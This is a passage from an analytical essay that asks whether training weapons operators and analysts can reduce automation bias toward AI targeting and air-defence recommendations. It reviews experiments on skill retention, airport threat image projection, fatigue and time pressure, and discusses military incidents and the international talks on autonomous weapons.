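Korteling and colleagues found only one experiment that tested whether people applied the training in a different setting without knowing they were being tested. Up to 52 days after playing a game designed to reduce confirmation bias, students worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Trained students were 19% less likely than untrained ones to choose the inferior solution that the case seemed to favour. The reviewers were unconvinced, partly because the students may only have learned the narrow trick of looking for evidence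 against a hypothesis. That skill would still be very useful to a weapons operator, since it is what an active-search drill tries to teach.

The review concludes that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and it recommends follow-ups of at least a year. The effects are also modest to begin with. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues combined 41 randomised trials of teaching against biases and found an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 60% of untrained people.

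These results are somewhat reassuring about whether operators will forget the training. They are much less informative about whether later experience will undo it, because the participants did not spend the eight or 12 weeks receiving hundreds of correct recommendations from a machine. A weapons operator does, and each one gives the operator a little more reason to disregard the training.

### Keeping a drill in practice

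How fast people forget also depends on what they have learned. In *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) trained 25 people extensively to manage faults in a spacecraft's life-support system, using an earlier version of the simulation from the Berlin experiments. Seventeen of them came back eight months later without having practised. The researchers expected a general decline in performance but did not find one. When faults were complex, however, the returning participants concentrated more on controlling the system and less on their other tasks.

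The group was small and had lost a third of its members, so a moderate decline is still possible. But they apparently retained a complex skill for eight months, which suggests that operators may still be able to diagnose a wrong label long after training. The experiment did not test whether they would choose to do so.

People forget fixed procedures more easily. In an initial two-hour session, Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant, a task that took at least 13 steps in the right order. A week later, three quarters of the students had a half-hour refresher, and the week after that all 240 had to start the plant again without help.

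The researchers compared three refreshers. In the practice refresher, students started the plant four times and could use the manual. In the skill test, they had one attempt without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. In symbolic rehearsal, they did exercises about the procedure, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. The researchers tried each refresher on three versions of the task.

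| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence that depends on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

The percentages are the share of possible mistakes that students made in the final test. At the end of the first session, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%, so students without a refresher forgot a lot in two weeks. The practice group had the lowest figure each time, but its difference from the skill-test group was statistically significant only for the sequence that depended on a temperature. The practice group may have benefited simply from more repetitions, because its students started the plant four times during the refresher and those in the skill-test group started it once.

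A verification drill is a sequence of steps, so it may fade in much the same way if crews rarely use it. Frank and Kluge describe a theory in which a skill stays in memory, but people lose access to it as newer and more frequently used knowledge interferes. For an operator who accepts labels all day, accepting would become the first response that comes to mind. On this theory, forgetting and overwriting partly overlap, because the same months of correct labels contribute to both.

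*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014), an earlier experiment with 68 people, found that two written refreshers, symbolic rehearsal and a test of procedural knowledge, helped people remember facts about the procedure, but their ability to carry it out declined moderately. A soldier could therefore pass an annual written exam on the system's known faults and still be slow to find one of those faults on the screen.

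None of these refresher experiments measured whether people accept wrong recommendations. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues note that little is known about refreshers for highly automated work. There seem to be no data on how long training against automation bias lasts in weapons crews. Nobody appears to have trained soldiers against it and then retested them months later with wrong labels from a system they had used in the meantime. Even a one-week follow-up of this kind seems to be missing for verification drills, for instruction in how the automation works, and for practice without it. The loss of manual skill among airline pilots is better documented, but a pilot who keeps that skill can still over-trust the autopilot.

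An army that has to set a schedule anyway could start with short practice every few weeks and measure how much of the training's effect crews lose between sessions. If crews who have been on duty lose more than crews who have been on leave, more frequent reminders won't solve the problem, and instructors should show crews more failures or explain better where the system's good record doesn't apply.

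### False bombs in real luggage

Airport security officers examine X-ray pictures of bags all day and hardly ever see a bomb, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. Many airports therefore use threat image projection to keep showing officers these rare objects. The software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When an officer presses a button to report a suspicious object, the software immediately shows whether it was a projected one. If it was, the officer examines the X-ray picture again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself.

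The invented example's rate of one in 80 falls within the 1% to 4% range. Projected threats keep officers expecting that a threat could appear, even after long runs of harmless bags, and give them feedback that their real work almost never provides.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projected threats seen by 728 officers at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers caught 79% of the items, and those who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. The researchers estimated that an officer one standard deviation better than average on projected threats would catch roughly 85% of the smuggled items.

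This shows that the projected threats measure a real ability, but not that they improve it. Officers found more projected threats over the years, but Buser and colleagues can't tell whether they had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the stored pictures. The airport had about 1,000 pictures for each type of machine and replaced at least 10% of them each year. Officers also found projected threats more often than real smuggled ones, so a high score overstates how safe the checkpoint is.

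The software did not record false alarms in a usable form either, because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. An officer who had only become more suspicious would therefore have scored as well as one who had become better at telling threats from harmless items.

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence that inserting trials with known targets and feedback helps. In one, people searching for a rare letter among similar ones missed fewer of the rare targets when these trials were added. When there were two different targets, the benefit was greater for the one that appeared more often in the inserted trials. This resembles the narrow protection that Bahner and colleagues found after failure exposure. A unit that inserted only misclassified aircraft could leave its crews unprepared for aircraft that the software fails to mark.

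The airport method also measures individuals better than an occasional exercise does. Buser and colleagues found that they needed about 100 projected threats per officer to distinguish good officers from weaker ones with the minimum reliability psychologists usually accept, and more once most officers were scoring near the top. Decisions about someone's job would require at least about 160. An operator who faces one staged failure per exercise would need about 100 exercises to reach the lower standard.

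### Could a weapons crew have inserted tests?

An airport can insert false threats because the correct response is harmless. The officer presses a button and looks at the bag again. If an instructor puts a false missile on a live air-defence display, the operator might launch a real missile in response.

Inserted tracks would recreate the situation behind the second Patriot shoot-down of 2003, which began with a false missile track. Suppose an army inserts one false track a day at each of 50 batteries, and crews hold fire 99.9% of the time. They would try to shoot at about 18 of the 18,250 false tracks in a year, and only a software lock would stop the missiles. A lock that blocked all firing during a test could prevent the crew from defending itself if a real attack began.

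The opposite mistake could be as deadly, because a crew that expects tests may take a real missile for one and lose the seconds it needs to respond. Other units might also receive the false track over the network and act on it without knowing it was a test. Mislabeling a real friendly aircraft would be worse still, since the crew would have a live target and a computer prompt to fire.

A targeting cell with minutes or hours for each decision has more room for such tests. The software could add old nominations to the queue, each with pictures that analysts had already studied and a known correct answer. It would have to reveal each test as soon as the operator decided, and block the nomination from going further. The old cases should include plenty of correct nominations, so that the tests measure suspicion as well as vigilance. The operators would also have to treat everything else in the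 queue as unverified. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no projected threat. An operator could similarly relax on learning that a nomination is not a test.

Even so, the block could fail, and an approved old nomination could then lead to an attack on a real building. It would be safer to keep the tests off the live system and run them just before the operators start work. In seven laboratory experiments on rare targets, the only method that made people find more of them was alternating long stretches in which targets were rare with short ones in which targets were common and people got feedback. Slowing people down did not make them more accurate.

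An air-defence crew could do such a block on a training console before each watch. It would take perhaps ten minutes and use recorded tracks, several of them wrongly labelled, with the correct answer shown after each decision. Nobody has shown that this works for wrong labels as it does for rare objects in a picture, or that the effect lasts through a watch. Crews might also learn to expect wrong labels only on the training console. An instructor could test for this by including the same wrong label, unannounced, in a full simulation several hours into the shift.

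## Whether training can be relied on in combat

Governments already count on training to keep people in control of automated weapons. The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI urges states to train personnel, partly to reduce automation bias. As quoted by Kahn and colleagues, it covers both the officers who approve the use of a system and the people who operate it. But it isn't legally binding and includes no test of whether the training has worked, so a state could honour it with as little as an afternoon of training.

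US forces are also bound by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, which requires weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must also teach them how a weapon's autonomy works and what its limits are in realistic conditions. The directive does not cap how many wrong recommendations a trained crew may follow.

The United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has drafted possible international rules. Its provisional text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", which could mean a better display as easily as a training course. The 18 December version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), treats every agreed passage as provisional until the group agrees on all of them.

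The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the adopted text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye disagreed and said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. In November, the 128 states in the underlying weapons convention met in Geneva. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that they could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The group's work on automation bias is therefore not binding.

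Most of the experiments that could justify relying on training used students at computer screens. An army that relies on training in combat has to assume that it works on professionals as well, including when they are tired, frightened or rushed. It also has to assume that operators can check the software's output against another source, and that their superiors will give them time to do so and accept their decision when they reject a recommendation.

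### From students to professionals

Professionals show the bias. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pictures of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates in front of them. The AI improved their work overall, but they gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%.

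Experts with more experience relied on the AI less, and so did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates. Experience may therefore give some protection against automation bias. Confidence is a less reliable sign of that protection, because a course can raise it without improving judgement, and an overconfident operator will also reject good advice.

Whether training reduces automation bias in professionals is much less clear. The Berlin experiments, which provide the best evidence for exposing trainees to automation failures, tested students. Training helped naval officers find more conflicting evidence, but it only made air traffic controllers more willing to report a conflict.

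The best reason for optimism is that the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable members of the public. Their attitudes are consistent with better calibration. Cadets were more likely than the public to see benefits in AI, and also more likely to worry about its dangers. The public agreed by a margin of about 27 percentage points that AI is more accurate than people, while the cadets disagreed by about seven. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education can improve how officers use AI, but acknowledge that they can't prove it caused the difference.

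The researchers also want to repeat the test with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers. Those results would be more useful for air defence, where sergeants often operate the console and may have spent years watching the system get things right. Neither the cadets nor the pathologists could make an omission error, since neither task included a problem that the AI failed to flag.

Years of correct recommendations could make a staged failure less effective. In the earlier example, an operator estimates the error rate from the labels seen so far and stops checking when the estimate falls to 1.25%. A newcomer who has seen 100 correct labels estimates the rate at 1/102, or just under 1%, and doesn't check. One staged failure raises the estimate to 2/103, or 1.9%, and the newcomer starts checking. For a veteran who has seen 10,000 correct labels, the same failure raises the estimate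 only from 0.01% to 0.02%, so the veteran still doesn't check.

A single failure might still shake a veteran operator's trust in the system, but the number of failures that worked on students may not be enough for a crew that has used it for years.

### A night without sleep

In 2011, the Berlin psychologists published a test of whether tired operators rely more on an automated aid, using 32 engineering students and the same simulated life-support system. Each student worked two sessions a week apart, one by day and one from four to eight in the morning after more than 20 hours awake. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until near the end of the second session, when it gave a false diagnosis. Half of the students received the false diagnosis by day and half at night.

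| Measure | By day | After more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Needed readings that students checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Students who followed the false diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The tired students checked more and made fewer commission errors. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were at risk of mistakes and tried harder to compensate. That extra effort made them worse at other tasks. At night, students became slower to click on the connection symbol as the session went on. Those with the more automated aid also had more trouble at night than by day when they had to go back to diagnosing faults by hand. A tired Patriot crew might likewise check its labels carefully but be slow to answer the radio, and a radio call could be how it learns that a friendly jet is coming home.

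The difference between seven students and one is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that tired crews are safer. These students lost one night's sleep, knew it would soon be over and had a fairly light workload. The researchers think the extra checking may partly have been a way of staying awake, which would help most when there is little else to do. A crew in the third week of a campaign is tired in a different way and may have no energy left to compensate.

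The experiment also provides little evidence on whether training remains effective under fatigue, because none of the students had experienced a false diagnosis beforehand. It does weaken the objection that fatigue always makes automation bias worse.

### Deciding in a hurry

Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the pictures. The experts did not give up correct estimates more often when they had to hurry, but their errors were larger. Without a time limit, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on their final answer as their own first estimate, and its influence grew when time was short.

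The same pull could affect analysts' estimates of how many civilians are in a building. If an analyst thinks there are ten and the software's estimate is two, giving both equal weight produces a final figure of six. A commander might approve a strike at six that they would have refused at ten. A count of accepted recommendations would miss this error, because the analyst moved toward the software's answer without accepting it.

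Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied less. The effect of time pressure probably depends on the task, and nobody seems to have measured it in trained weapons crews.

The experiments hardly matter when a crew has too little time to check the system's advice. The Berlin students, tested by day after hours of training and with every reading one click away, took nearly 20 seconds to issue a repair order. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds. Training might speed up a check, but a crew that needs 20 seconds and has ten must either skip part of the check or miss the deadline.

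Researchers can study time pressure more easily than fear, because they can't put people in real danger. CSET concludes from the Vincennes incident that even a crew trained to be sceptical of a system can misread it under extreme stress. But this was a single incident, and a crew with different training might have done worse.

Supporters of training could reply that armies have always trained people to act while afraid, largely by repeating a drill until it takes little thought. This is a serious argument for drilling the steps of a check, but people can complete a routine that takes little thought without noticing what the readings show. A verification drill has to be familiar enough for a frightened crew to carry out, and the crew still has to notice a reading that doesn't fit. It isn't known how far a crew can do both.

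### Something to check against

In the Berlin simulation, the readings were always correct, even when the aid was wrong. Weapons operators often can't count on correct readings. If interference creates a false track on a radar, the display shows the speed and height of an aircraft that does not exist. An operator can carefully compare the label with those values and still find that they agree.

Suppose a second source of information reveals 90% of the software's errors when it is independent of the software. If half of the errors come from data the two share, the second source repeats those errors and reveals only 45% of the total. Better training can't raise that figure, because the operator already checks every time, but a second radar in another place or a call to the air base could.

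The problem can also occur further up the chain of command. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts an incident, reported by CNN in September 2026, in which the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because it believed the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The belief came from an "entirely false" report by an analyst who had used AI. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

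To Keating, this looks like a textbook example of automation bias, and it may be one. But the reporting doesn't show how the analyst used the AI or what the analyst checked. The analyst may have ignored contrary evidence or had none, so it is unclear whether training would have helped.

The case is more informative about the people who received the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from. In her view, AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the source. An officer who reads a finished report can't check it against the evidence unless the analyst passes the evidence on. Training could therefore teach people who approve operations to find out, before acting, which facts someone has confirmed without the AI. This works only if analysts keep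 a record of their sources and have time to answer.

### Time to check and permission to refuse

Witnesses at the congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it, as Oliverio reports. Suppose six analysts receive 60 nominations an hour, and a proper check takes one analyst 15 minutes. They can check 24 nominations an hour, or 40%. If training cuts the time for a check to 12 minutes, they can check half. If their commander instead halves the flow of nominations, they can check 80% without training.

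Reducing the number of nominations means fewer strikes, and some of the strikes given up might have saved lives. Whether to accept that is a decision about how to fight, which an operator can't make by being more careful. If the commander keeps all 60 nominations an hour and requires an answer to each, the analysts have to approve or refuse at least 30 of them without a proper check, even after the training.

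The Army and the Navy have made this kind of decision differently for quite similar air-defence systems. CSET reports that the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. On Navy ships with Aegis, several sailors work on identifying a track, and they can identify it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A course that taught operators to question labels would have suited Navy practice, but it would have trained Patriot crews of that time to resist the default.

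But the Navy's approach had its limits too. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might malfunction, and told them to seek confirmation from other air units. If time was short and the right reply didn't come, they were to assume that the contact was an enemy, even though a malfunction could also explain the missing reply.

Accounts of Lavender, an Israeli system that proposed suspected Hamas members as targets in Gaza, also disagree about where the fault lay. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp", although the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Training operators would not have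 been enough on either account. If the decisions were rushed, the operators needed more time, and if commanders had accepted the error rate, an operator who objected would have been challenging policy.

Even an excellent operator will refuse some correct recommendations. Course A's operator, for example, refused ten wrong recommendations and ten correct ones. A commander who rebukes this operator for every mistaken refusal will do so after half of all refusals, even though the operator has very good judgement.

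The commander may not see when a refusal saves lives. A missed target is obvious when the enemy fires from it the next day, but the unit's records usually don't show that a family survived because an analyst refused a nomination. A commander who judges by visible results would gradually teach analysts to approve more. To avoid this, a unit could have someone outside the chain of command review a sample of refusals and approvals, and judge each by the evidence available at the time.

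People are not always under pressure to act, however. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the result is the same. This might make it easier for an analyst to refuse a strike on a distant building, but it is less likely to help a crew hold fire when their own base is under missile attack.

### Training or redesign

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Yet in an experiment Reichenbach and colleagues published later that year, students who had experienced a false diagnosis were less likely to follow the next one. The two findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Experiencing a failure differs from simple practice, and it seems to have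 reduced the errors without eliminating them.

Whether a reduction is enough depends on how often operators can use their training. In the earlier example of 100 crews that each receive one false recommendation to fire, training cut the number that follow it from about 20 to four or five. Suppose that only 35 crews have both independent information and time to use it, and that training makes no difference to the rest. Training would then prevent five or six wrong shots instead of about 16, and about 15 crews would still fire.

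Even this is probably too optimistic, since crews with no means of checking would follow the software more than a fifth of the time. The conditions also tend to fail together. Jamming can make the software err more often while also spoiling the data the crew would use to catch the errors, and an attack leaves less time to check. A trained crew may do well on most days but be unable to help when the software is at its worst.

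This is the most serious objection to relying on training in combat. It supports Hawley's view that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise complex automation reliably, though he still pressed the Army to train its crews better.

People with more faith in training can point out that operators often have more than ten seconds to decide. A targeting cell may have hours, and a Patriot crew on a quiet watch may have several minutes and a list of planned flights. With that much time, five or six fewer wrong shots in every 100 would probably underestimate the benefit of training, and each wrong shot avoided could save an aircrew or a family.

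Redesigning a system can also fail. According to CSET, Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 after investigators found that its driver-assistance system did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla sent out new software with more prominent alerts and extra checks, but users could ignore some of the new features, and the US road-safety regulator opened another investigation the following April. The students in Skitka's study also ignored a prompt to verify, so adding a warning to a targeting display may not achieve much.

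A design change can make training more necessary. When Boeing added software to the 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, it did not explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would when it judged how dangerous a malfunction would be. An army that changes how Patriot classifies tracks without retraining its crews would risk a similar mismatch.

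Better training can't fully make up for a confusing display. When ice disrupted the speed readings of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot shut off and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall. The large number of alerts made it very hard for them to recognise what was happening. Critics also blamed the loss of flying skill after long reliance on automation. More practice flying by hand might have helped the pilots, and so might clearer warnings.

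CSET therefore argues that armed forces should work on users, design and organisation together. This is persuasive, but an army with a limited budget still has to choose what to do first. If operators have good information and time but don't use them, training is the obvious place to start. If the information is missing, engineers have to supply it. If a crew has both but its orders don't allow it to refuse, the army needs to change those orders.

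Some errors are also easier to prevent by changing the software than by training its operators. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, mostly children, on the first day of the 2026 war. Keating reports that outdated data were the likely cause, though Maven's role is still unclear. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. Training might persuade an analyst to ask how old the data are, but software can compare dates for every target without getting tired.

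The tired Berlin students who had the most trouble returning to manual work were those whose aid had automated the most. Research from 1995 by the human-factors specialist Mica Endsley and a colleague also suggested that people have more difficulty taking over as the level of automation rises. An army could therefore choose to automate less, leaving part of the classification to the crew so that they keep following the air picture. This would be slower, which may be acceptable on a quiet watch but not during a missile salvo.

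The European Union's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to be aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. A defence ministry that required only awareness training would also fail to deal adequately with those causes. It could also blame operators for following a wrong label that they had neither the time nor the information to question, since it would have records of them passing the course.
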